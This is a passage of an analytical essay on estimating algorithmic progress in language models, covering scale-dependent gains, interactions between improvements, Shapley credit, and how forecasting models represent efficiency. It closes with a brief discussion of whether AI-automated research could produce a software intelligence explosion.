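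The scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues covered almost exactly this range. If they had tested a mixture of experts at the bottom of the range, they might have concluded that the method was harmful.

It is less clear whether mixtures have a different scaling exponent in general. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law, so the gain would barely change with compute. The experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest that the gain does grow, but much more slowly than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Steady growth of 26% per tenfold increase in compute would be hard to detect in a study that covered only one or two orders of magnitude.

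If the gain were 7 instead of 2, the total would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. But part of the difference between the two gains comes from better recipes, including the more finely divided experts that researchers adopted from 2024 onwards. Gundlach and colleagues exclude these because their estimate stops at 2023. A gain of about 2 may be right for the older mixture-of-experts models.

### Filtering text when text is scarce

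Filtering web text can go from helpful to harmful as compute grows. A filter removes pages that seem unlikely to teach the model much, such as spam or lists of repeated phrases. A developer who has only enough compute to train on a small part of the web should choose the best part. But with enough compute to train on all of it, a developer who filters has to repeat the remaining text many times, while the unfiltered text still includes pages the model hasn't seen.

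In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared the whole sample with five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50% of the text and the strictest, which imitates the DCLM dataset, kept 2%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for various lengths of time and measured the average loss on three other collections of text.

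The unfiltered sample was the worst choice at low compute but the best at the highest compute, where the largest model reached a loss of 3.37. This reversal required both a large model and long training. The 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text was still improving after 100 billion tokens, but it showed no sign of catching up with models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions.

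One possible explanation is that a large model can learn to tell good text from bad and handle them separately, while in a small model the two kinds compete for the same parameters. Mohri and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear network, treating each kind of text as a separate task with its own inputs. The network can learn every task without interference once its capacity at least equals the number of tasks.

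Another experiment tested how much bad text a large model can tolerate by adding web pages with their words in random order. These pages hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with them than without them, even when they made up most of the text. The shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together.

The crossover depends on the amount of text as well as on compute. For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the text, after about 1 pass through a sample of 670 million tokens. It took 3 passes with 2 billion tokens and 10 passes with 10 billion. A larger sample leaves more fresh text after filtering, so the filter remains useful for longer.

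Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, roughly the whole of Common Crawl before 2023. They fixed either the number of tokens per parameter at 600 or the number of passes through the text at four, and both methods gave a crossover near 10^30 FLOP. The largest training runs so far have used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 10^30 FLOP run with four passes through the text would need a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

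Filtering still saves compute, and probably will for some time. The crossover point is very uncertain because the largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than Common Crawl. The experiments also used only dense models and no synthetic text. If synthetic text works like extra high-quality text, it should push the crossover further away.

Once a model has learned all it can from the filtered text, the compute-equivalent gain of filtering falls to zero, because no amount of further training on that text would match the result of training on the unfiltered text. A forecaster who multiplied total progress by a filtering gain measured in small runs would then get both the direction and the size of the effect wrong.

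### When obsolescence depends on compute

Two methods can be close rivals at one scale and very unequal at another. Two loss lines with different slopes and the same floor cross at

C* = (K₂/K₁)^(1/(a₂ − a₁))

The crossing point for the LSTM and the Modern Transformer is about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. This figure is only a rough guide, because it is a thousand times below the compute of the runs used in the fit. However, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites the 2021 speech study as evidence that LSTMs are more efficient at small scales. The LSTM has been obsolete for years for developers of large language models, who all train with far more compute than this, but it might still be a reasonable choice for a tiny model on a cheap sensor.

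The same thing can happen to two improvements in one system. Suppose A has a gain of 4 at every scale, while B's gain doubles with each hundredfold increase in the old system's compute. Suppose also that they fix the same problem, so using both is only as good as using the better one.

| Compute of old system (FLOP) | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Joint gain | Factor lost by removing A | Factor lost by removing B |
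|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10^24 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

At 10^18 FLOP, A makes B obsolete. At 10^22 FLOP, B makes A obsolete, although A's gain when tested alone is still 4. At 10^20 FLOP, a leave-one-out study would find that removing either one makes no difference, because the other provides the same gain, but removing both would quadruple the compute needed.

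The interaction factor is 0.5 in the first row and 0.25 in the other three, so it shows that A and B are substitutes throughout but not which one is redundant in each row. To call an improvement obsolete, a researcher has to give the range of compute in which removing it does no harm. A laboratory that runs its tests at 10^18 FLOP and its main training at 10^24 would keep A, reject B, and use four times as much compute as necessary.

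## Estimating cumulative progress and dividing the credit

Nobody has tested every change that developers made to language models over a decade, so estimates of total progress mostly come from statistical analysis of published models. Analysts record each model's release date, training compute and performance, then estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen.

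The simplest method is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. Ho and colleagues found that the compute requirement halved every 14.9 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, but every 5.9 months for models about as good as GPT-2. A single pair of models can also distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that extrapolating from that pair alone gives a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

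### A trend that depends only on the date

To use all their models at once, Ho and colleagues took the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters and data with effective amounts that grow exponentially over time:

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t),  D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the model's publication date, in years after a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of progress in using parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The main version of the formula lets A and B differ between the three collections of test text. It leaves out the irreducible loss E because E is hard to estimate well from the data.

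The dataset contained 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. In the best fit, g_N is about 0.06 and g_D is about 0.90. The total rate is 0.96, so effective compute doubles every ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months, even if developers never enlarge their models or datasets. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total, because neither rate alone is clearly different from zero.

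This formula represents a model's algorithms only by their date, so an LSTM and a Transformer published on the same day get the same multiplier. It has no terms for improvements A and B, so it can't include an interaction factor between them. One advantage is that the models in the dataset already combined many improvements, so the estimate reflects their joint gains and doesn't depend on multiplying separate ones. But the formula also assumes that progress is equally fast every year, in every laboratory and at every level of compute.

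Ho and colleagues tested some of these assumptions by comparing how well about 90 versions of the formula predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time explained 88% to 91% of the variance, against about 91% for the main version. We therefore can't determine from the published models whether algorithms gave the same gain at every scale or helped large models more.

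The figure of 22,000 for total progress between 2014 and 2023 comes from extending the trend over the whole period, so small differences in the rate change it a lot. Over exactly nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000, and one of 8.4 months gives 7,400. The ends of the confidence interval give roughly 190 and 17,000,000.

Ho and colleagues describe the extrapolation as naive, and they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also warn that some improvements, such as a particular tokenizer or choice of settings, probably become obsolete as models grow, while recent improvements may do little for small models. Their results therefore don't imply that a developer with a 2014 compute budget could use every modern method and match a model trained with 22,000 times as much compute.

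### Later estimates of the yearly rate

The 2024 estimate covers only the loss after pretraining, the main training run. Later studies mostly use benchmarks, and their estimates are higher and even less certain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It first estimates how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe. The average for three families of Llama models was 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. It then estimates that capability among leading models rose by 0.297 points a year after allowing for compute. Matching that yearly rise by scaling alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

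A small change in the slope has a large effect on the estimated rate because the slope appears in the exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. Looking at the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate from 6 to 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line for each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate is 16× per year, and a weighted average is 60×. The post's overall forecast for the following year is 20×. These figures include post-training and measure how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. These developers can also train on the outputs of stronger models. In an online discussion of the post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*,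 one participant argued that its estimates were too high but that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reassessed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a factor of about 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also gave a reason to doubt such a high rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year implies roughly a millionfold gain, yet their algorithms look fairly similar. Better data and scale-dependent gains might explain the discrepancy, but Ho was not sure they were enough.

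*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four estimates and got a rate of 2.5. The main estimate comes from research on the prices of open models and concerns the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise puts algorithmic progress in running models at about 3 a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

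| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected changes, extrapolated from small runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Depends on the extrapolation |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up on benchmarks, including post-training | 20 | 2 to 200 |
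| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 range of 2 to 6 times a year, but Epoch AI reports that the 2024 method gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. It is plausible that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls several-fold each year. The higher figures shouldn't replace the 2.7 in calculations about pretraining loss, because much of the additional progress they include comes from data and post-training.

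### Better algorithms and bigger budgets in the same laboratory

A further problem with all the estimates based on published models is that developers' choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good their algorithms are. An analyst who can't observe the quality of each laboratory's algorithms may then misjudge how much compute helps, and therefore how much progress came from everything else.

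Suppose that ten times as much compute raises a model's score by 1 point if the algorithms stay the same. In 2020 a small laboratory and a large one each release a model, the large one using ten times as much compute. By 2023 each laboratory uses ten times as much compute as it did in 2020, and its algorithms are ten times as efficient, so both scores have risen by 2 points. The true algorithmic gain is a factor of 10.

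If the large laboratory also has better algorithms, worth half a point, its model scores 1.5 points higher than the small laboratory's. The analyst concludes that ten times as much compute is worth 1.5 points, and so attributes only 0.5 of the 2 points gained since 2020 to algorithms. At 1.5 points per tenfold increase, the analyst reports that better algorithms were equivalent to 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as much compute.

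Now suppose the large laboratory's algorithms are worse by half a point. Its model scores only 0.5 points higher, so the analyst thinks that ten times as much compute adds 0.5 points. Algorithms then seem to account for the other 1.5 points, equivalent to three tenfold increases in compute, and the analyst reports a 1,000-fold gain.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes this argument about the 2024 study. He simplifies its formula by ignoring the parameter term and the irreducible loss, and adds a term ε for how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind the trend:

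ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β·g_D·t − β·ε

An analyst who fits the formula without ε gets the right answer only if ε is unrelated to the amount of data. If laboratories with more data also have better algorithms, the fitted β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If those laboratories have worse algorithms, β is usually too low and the rate is too high.

Data and algorithm quality could be positively correlated across laboratories, since the same engineering skill might produce both large datasets and good algorithms. They could also be negatively correlated, since a laboratory with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without scaling up very far, while its rivals try to make up the difference with data. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 reduced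 the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

The exponents suggest that the 2024 study overstated progress. Its β is 0.04, whereas Whitfill takes a value of about 0.37 from experiments that held the algorithms fixed. Since g_D is the fitted effect of time divided by β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make the rate about nine times lower. (The exponent of 0.28 in the original Chinchilla formula would make it seven times lower.)

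If the growth rate is nine times too high, correcting it reduces the total gain from 22,000 to 22,000^(1/9), or about 3. That is too low to be credible, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 for the Modern Transformer over the LSTM in small runs. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

One reason may be that the main formula in the 2024 study has no term for irreducible loss, which experimenters usually subtract before they fit an exponent. Leaving it out makes loss appear to fall more slowly as data increases. But Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they included it, and they suspect that the range of model sizes is the cause. Most of their models used between about 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where curves with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

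Controlled experiments avoid the bias because the researcher decides what budget each algorithm gets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids it by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. But it had enough data for only three families of four models each, all from the same company.

### Progress measured against different references

Even perfect data would not yield a single rate of progress if gains depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and from then on only train larger Transformers. By 2025, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times what it was in 2018. An analyst who measures every model against the LSTM would report that algorithms improved by 39% a year over that period, even though they did not change after the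 switch.

The exponents calculated earlier show how large this effect could be. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28 or C^0.39, depending on which architecture's compute we start from. Gundlach and colleagues take the training compute of notable models to have grown 4.1-fold a year. The gain therefore grows each year by a factor of

4.1^0.28 ≈ 1.5  or  4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.7

with no new algorithm. The most compute-intensive models have grown faster, by about 5-fold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which would raise these factors to about 1.6 and 1.9.

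Gundlach and colleagues make the point with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of increasing size. The series improves by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but by 0% measured against dense Transformers. The 0% follows from their assumption that a mixture of experts always has a gain of 2. If the gain instead grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, as the formula from Tian and colleagues implies when 3.1% of the experts are active, the series improves by about 15% a year against dense Transformers.

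It is less clear how much of this apparent progress the 2024 estimate includes. A fit to Transformers alone would correctly attribute the improvement to compute, but Ho and colleagues used the same exponents for 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. If Transformers benefit more from compute, shared exponents understate how much scaling helped them. Because the recent models are mostly large Transformers, the fit would then attribute some of their advantage from scaling to their date. As a check, Ho and colleagues fitted the non-Transformers separately. The central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include no progress at all.

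One alternative is to hold compute fixed, as Forethought did using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 7 months if the budget grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Almost all the progress at that fixed budget came from the switch to the Transformer. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

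The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing new models with the LSTM shows how much compute developers saved by abandoning it. To find out whether recent research has helped, we should compare new models with the best method developers already had, using the same training compute for both.

### How Shapley values divide a joint gain

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid having to choose one order of adoption by averaging over all of them.

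Two improvements can be added in only two orders. In the earlier example where B makes A obsolete, the old system needs 120 units of compute, A alone reduces this to 60, and B reduces it to 40 with or without A.

| Order | Gain credited to A | Gain credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 1.5 |
| B, then A | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value (geometric mean) | 1.41 | 2.12 |

The geometric mean is the right average because gains multiply. The two Shapley values multiply to 3, the joint gain, so they account for all of it without double counting. On a logarithmic scale, A gets 32% of the credit and B gets 68%.

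The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two improvements. If g_A is the gain from A alone and I is the interaction factor, A's Shapley value is g_A·√I, which here is 2 × √0.5 = 1.41. With more than two improvements, each interaction is split equally among the improvements involved.

Equal division is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure what a developer would gain or lose by adding or removing an improvement. In this example, A gets almost a third of the credit, but a developer could remove it from the final system and lose nothing. For the complements discussed earlier, which together reduce the requirement to 12 units, A's Shapley value is 2.58, but removing A would multiply the compute needed by 3.33.

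### Scaling's share of the credit

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit between scaling and algorithms. For pairs of models, they used their fitted formula to calculate how much of the fall in perplexity came from more parameters, more data, and better use of each. Scaling received 60% to 95% of the credit and algorithms 5% to 40%.

| Earlier model | Later model | Scaling | Algorithms |
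|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |

The second row compares an LSTM with a Transformer, but the formula accounts for algorithmic progress only through the date. The 21% therefore reflects two years of average algorithmic progress, not the Transformer's own contribution. The split would have been identical if the 2018 model had been another LSTM with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data.

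These shares also depend on how fast developers scaled up compute. Suppose algorithms improve 10-fold. If compute also grows 10-fold, algorithms get half of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 1,000-fold, they get a quarter, even though they improved by the same amount. Ho and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that algorithms' share of the credit fell over time, because spending on compute rose sharply around 2018 and they found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress.

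A different way of counting gives algorithms more credit. Ho and colleagues combine the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with a roughly million-fold increase in compute since 2014. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* quotes a later, informal guess by Anson Ho of about 50% for all software progress, which is higher mainly because it includes post-training. The post's own guess is 55%, which corresponds to yearly growth of 6.3-fold from software and 4.5-fold from compute.

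We can't tell from any of these splits what would have happened without better algorithms. Scaling and algorithms may complement each other in a way the formula leaves out, because developers had more reason to buy compute once they had a network that could use it well. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the Transformer may have made some of the gains from scaling possible. In that case, part of the 60% to 95% credited to scaling depended on the Transformer. But without the Transformer, researchers might have put more work into recurrent networks and recovered some of the loss.

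### Why the Transformer's share is 20% or 72%

Ho and colleagues attribute about 20% of the total progress to the Transformer, while the figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply 72%. The estimates differ mainly because the two studies use different equations.

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added one constant, s, to their formula for Transformers and left the exponents the same for all models:

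Transformer: L = s·(A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β)

other models: L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

In the fitted model, using the Transformer architecture lowers the loss by 4.6%, so s is about 0.954. Loss falls so slowly with compute that matching this reduction by scaling would take 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, 7.2 is about 20% of 22,000.

The constant s lowers the loss by the same proportion at every size, so the gain can hardly change with compute, rising only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues instead gave each architecture its own exponent, so in their extrapolation the gain grows with compute and reaches 352 at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72% of their total of 3,360.

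The totals also differ, but they matter less. The Transformer's share is 59% when its gain of 352 is measured against the larger total of 22,000, and only 24% when its gain of 7.2 is measured against the smaller total of 3,360. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the Transformer's own gain, which depends on whether the equation lets its exponent differ. With a shared exponent, any advantage that grows with scale shows up in the fit as an effect of the date or of scaling, so an analyst would attribute it to a stream of later improvements or to bigger budgets.

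Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. This supports a gain above 7.2 and is outside the 2024 study's 95% interval. But the recurrent model was three years older than the Transformer, so some of the gain may come from other improvements.

The 72% figure has weaknesses too. It depends on the long extrapolation described earlier, and it is a share of only the changes that Gundlach and colleagues included. They left out better data and tokenizers because the evidence was too uncertain. If we multiply the total by the rough gains they cite, 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenizers, it rises to about 17,000 and the Transformer's share falls to 60%. This assumes that data and tokenizers don't interact with the architecture, which nobody has tested.

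## Putting interactions into progress models

A progress model forecasts AI capability from compute, algorithms and research effort. Nearly all current models start from the product

effective compute = C × S

where C is training compute and S is algorithmic efficiency, a single number for all the improvements in use. They differ in what makes S grow. The simplest raise it by a fixed percentage each year. More elaborate ones use a form of the equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

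dS/dt = θ·S^(1−β)·R^λ

R is research effort and θ sets how productive it is. If β is positive, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, because researchers made the easy discoveries first. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

### How current models write the efficiency term

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the world economy, uses spending on software research as R. S multiplies all usable compute, including the compute that runs finished models. The model also assumes a maximum for S, and growth in S slows as it approaches that maximum. *GATE* acknowledges that a single number can't capture "how improvements may vary across different scales of computation".

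*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the newer model from the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The model calculates research effort by multiplying research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, by the rate at which a company can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so extra programmers only partly make up for a shortage of chips. In a 2026 revision, the simulated company also has to train a new AI model before it benefits from a new algorithm.

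*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses experiment compute alone as R. If experiment compute grows at a constant exponential rate, the long-run growth rate of S is λ/β times that rate.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* focuses on this same ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The paper puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

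In all four models, S doesn't depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues criticise AI 2027 and GATE for assuming smooth efficiency gains at any level of compute. The criticism is fair for training runs, but in the newer AI Futures model a shortage of compute slows research by limiting experiments.

### Adding interactions, replacement and scale

A fuller version of the efficiency term can use the quantities defined in earlier sections. Let g_i(C) be the gain from improvement i alone at training compute C, and I_ij(C) the interaction factor of improvements i and j. Then

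log S = Σ log g_i(C) + Σ log I_ij(C) − D(C)

The sum of gains covers every improvement that developers have adopted. The sum of interactions covers every pair of improvements still in use, with further terms for larger groups. D is the combined log gain of the improvements that later designs have replaced. Multiplying published gains together accounts for only the sum of gains, and usually treats each gain as constant.

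The modeller has to measure all the gains against the same reference algorithm. Rotary encoding works only with attention, so it has no separate gain over an LSTM. The modeller can therefore treat the Transformer as one improvement over the LSTM, and rotary encoding as an addition to the Transformer.

Efficiency can now grow for two reasons. On a logarithmic scale,

growth of S = growth from new ideas at fixed C + ε × growth of C

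where ε is the percentage by which efficiency rises when training compute rises by 1% and the ideas stay the same. The new-ideas term includes an idea's own gain and its interactions with everything already in use, minus whatever it displaces. Interactions can also contribute to ε. For example, Muon caused exploding attention logits more often as Moonshot AI's models grew, so QK-Clip became a stronger complement to Muon with scale.

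The results in earlier sections give a rough value for ε. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, and the gain from a mixture of experts as about C^0.10. If these two improvements don't interact, ε is about 0.5 when the LSTM is the reference. With a constant ε, the formula for effective compute becomes

effective compute = C^(1+ε) × N

where N depends only on ideas. A modeller could therefore allow for scale by adding one parameter to any of the four models.

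### One past, two forecasts

Two hypothetical worlds look identical today. In both, training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency, measured against a fixed old method, grows 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold.

In the scale-free world, no gain depends on compute, and new ideas provide the whole factor of 3. In the scale-dependent world, efficiency rises as the square root of training compute. The 4-fold annual growth in compute doubles efficiency each year without any new ideas, so new ideas provide only the remaining factor of 1.5.

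The worlds separate when compute growth changes.

| Yearly growth of training compute | Efficiency, scale-free | Efficiency, scale-dependent | Effective compute, scale-free | Effective compute, scale-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3 | 3.4 | 15 | 16.8 |
| 4-fold | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2-fold | 3 | 2.1 | 6 | 4.2 |
| None | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The 5-fold row matches the recent growth for leading language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If compute stops growing and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, capability improves at 44% of its previous rate in the scale-free world but only 16% in the scale-dependent one. After five years, efficiency will have risen 243-fold in the first case and 7.6-fold in the second.

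We can't easily tell from past data which world we are in, because compute and ideas grew together. The best evidence comes from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which gives a 21,400-fold total gain at 2025 budgets. James Tillman of Forethought compares this with a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. He dates both gains to the period from 2017 to 2025, which gives the halving times of about 7 and 13 months mentioned earlier.

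Those dates seem to be wrong. The paper measures progress from 2012, and Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI converts a total of over 20,000-fold into 2.23-fold a year, which implies about 12 years. Over 12 years, the halving times would be about 10 and 20 months.

The correction lowers both rates but doesn't change their ratio. On a logarithmic scale, progress at fixed compute is about half as fast as progress with growing compute, whichever period we use. The two totals imply an ε of about 0.4, so the square root is a reasonable assumption, though slightly strong. With an ε of 0.4, progress would fall from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year when compute stopped growing. But all of these estimates depend on the long extrapolation from small LSTMs described earlier.

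The reference algorithm matters here too. In the scale-dependent world, a year of new ideas multiplies effective compute by 1.5, measured against the old method. But effective compute there rises as C^1.5, so a developer using today's methods could match those ideas with 1.5^(1/1.5), or about 1.3, times as much training compute. Measured against today's methods, efficiency therefore grows about 1.3-fold a year, both before and after compute stops growing. The capability forecast is the same with either reference. The AI Futures Model avoids the problem in principle by defining effective compute in terms of present-day training methods, but its forecasts will still be too high if the modellers take past efficiency growth from a study with an older reference. This could matter a lot, because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that software provides most of the progress towards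 human-level AI in most of its simulations.

### Overlap among later ideas

The forecast so far assumes that the gains from each year's new ideas multiply with those from every other year. But ideas could overlap more once compute stops growing. Larger training runs tend to create new problems, such as instability, for researchers to fix. At a fixed size, more of the new ideas may address the same few problems.

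Suppose the ideas found in any two years after the stop have an interaction factor of 0.95. Five years contain ten such pairs, so the total gain is multiplied by 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

| Years since compute stopped growing | Scale-free | Scale-free with overlap | Scale-dependent | Scale-dependent with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 243 | 145 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
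| 8 | 6,561 | 1,560 | 26 | 6.1 |

In the scale-dependent world, this mild overlap stops progress after eight years. The ninth year's ideas would give a factor of 1.5 on their own, but their overlap with earlier ideas reduces this to slightly below 1, so developers would leave them out and the total gain would stay at 6.1. Weak complements increase the gain. With an interaction factor of 1.05, it would be 12 after five years, compared with 7.6 without interactions.

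In the models described above, the exponent β and GATE's ceiling both partly account for overlap between improvements. But β also reflects how hard ideas are to find, so a researcher who estimates it from past progress can't separate the effect of ideas taking longer to discover from the effect of ideas adding less because other ideas had already solved the same problem.

Freezing compute can also slow progress by limiting experiments. Suppose efficiency is growing at a rate of 3-fold a year when experiment compute stops growing. In the Jones equation with β = 1 and experiment compute as the only input, efficiency then rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The slowdown is gradual because the same number of experiments still produces ideas, but the ideas get harder to find. By contrast, where gains depend on the size of training runs, the rate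 drops as soon as the runs stop growing.

### Adding to the stock of ideas or replacing it

Economists have two standard ways to represent a growing stock of ideas. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, known as an expanding-variety model, each successful research project adds a new kind of capital good, and firms keep using all the old kinds. Leaving out labour, output is proportional to

Σ x_i^a

where x_i is the quantity of good i and *a* is between 0 and 1. Because the goods enter as a sum, having more of one doesn't change how much another adds.

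In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of creative destruction, each success produces a better version of the same good, which drives the previous version out of the market. After *n* successes, productivity is

A_n = A_0·γ^n

where γ is the size of each step. Only the latest version is in use.

For language models, expanding variety corresponds to a list of components that developers keep stacking. Their compute gains multiply, so the logarithms of those gains add. Creative destruction corresponds to a series of architectures, each with a gain over the best system before it. Both processes can produce the same path for S, so a model with a single efficiency term can't distinguish them. However, they require different measurements. If components stack, a forecaster can use each one's gain over the original system, but if architectures replace one another, the forecaster needs each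 one's gain over the tuned system it replaced.

Under expanding variety, a new laboratory has to learn every component to catch up, but under creative destruction it can copy the latest design and skip the earlier ones. If the steps are large and rare, creative destruction also makes progress more uneven. Gundlach and colleagues interpret their results this way, as long periods of refinement with occasional changes of architecture. If they are right, a smooth trend fitted across one such change will poorly predict progress in the years before the next.

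In Aghion and Howitt's model, a firm has less incentive to invest in a product that it expects a rival to replace soon. Similarly, a laboratory has less incentive to develop improvements that work only in the current architecture if it expects a new one soon.

The history in earlier sections fits a mixture of the two. Developers replaced recurrence but kept subword tokens and Adam, and later brought recurrence back alongside attention. One way to combine the models is to give each architecture *k* its own list of improvements:

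log S(C) = the largest, over all *k*, of [log G_k(C) + M_k(C)]

G_k is the gain of the plain architecture *k* over the reference, and M_k is the joint gain, on a logarithmic scale, of the improvements that work with that architecture. A hybrid counts as a separate architecture. The formula needs no separate term for displaced improvements, because they drop out when a different architecture takes the lead.

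It also allows for progress that doesn't show up in S at first. Researchers can improve an architecture for years without changing S, because another architecture is still ahead. S starts to reflect their work only when that architecture takes the lead. Additional compute can also put the trailing architecture ahead if it has the steeper scaling exponent.

### Could AI speed up its own research without more compute?

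A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, improve their own algorithms and so do the research faster, on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this is plausible because AI software already seems to improve faster than the research effort behind it grows. The first systems able to fully automate the research could then produce far better systems within months.

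The Jones equation shows where the threshold lies. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. The equation becomes

(dS/dt)/S ∝ S^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the loop dies out. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, only just above the threshold.

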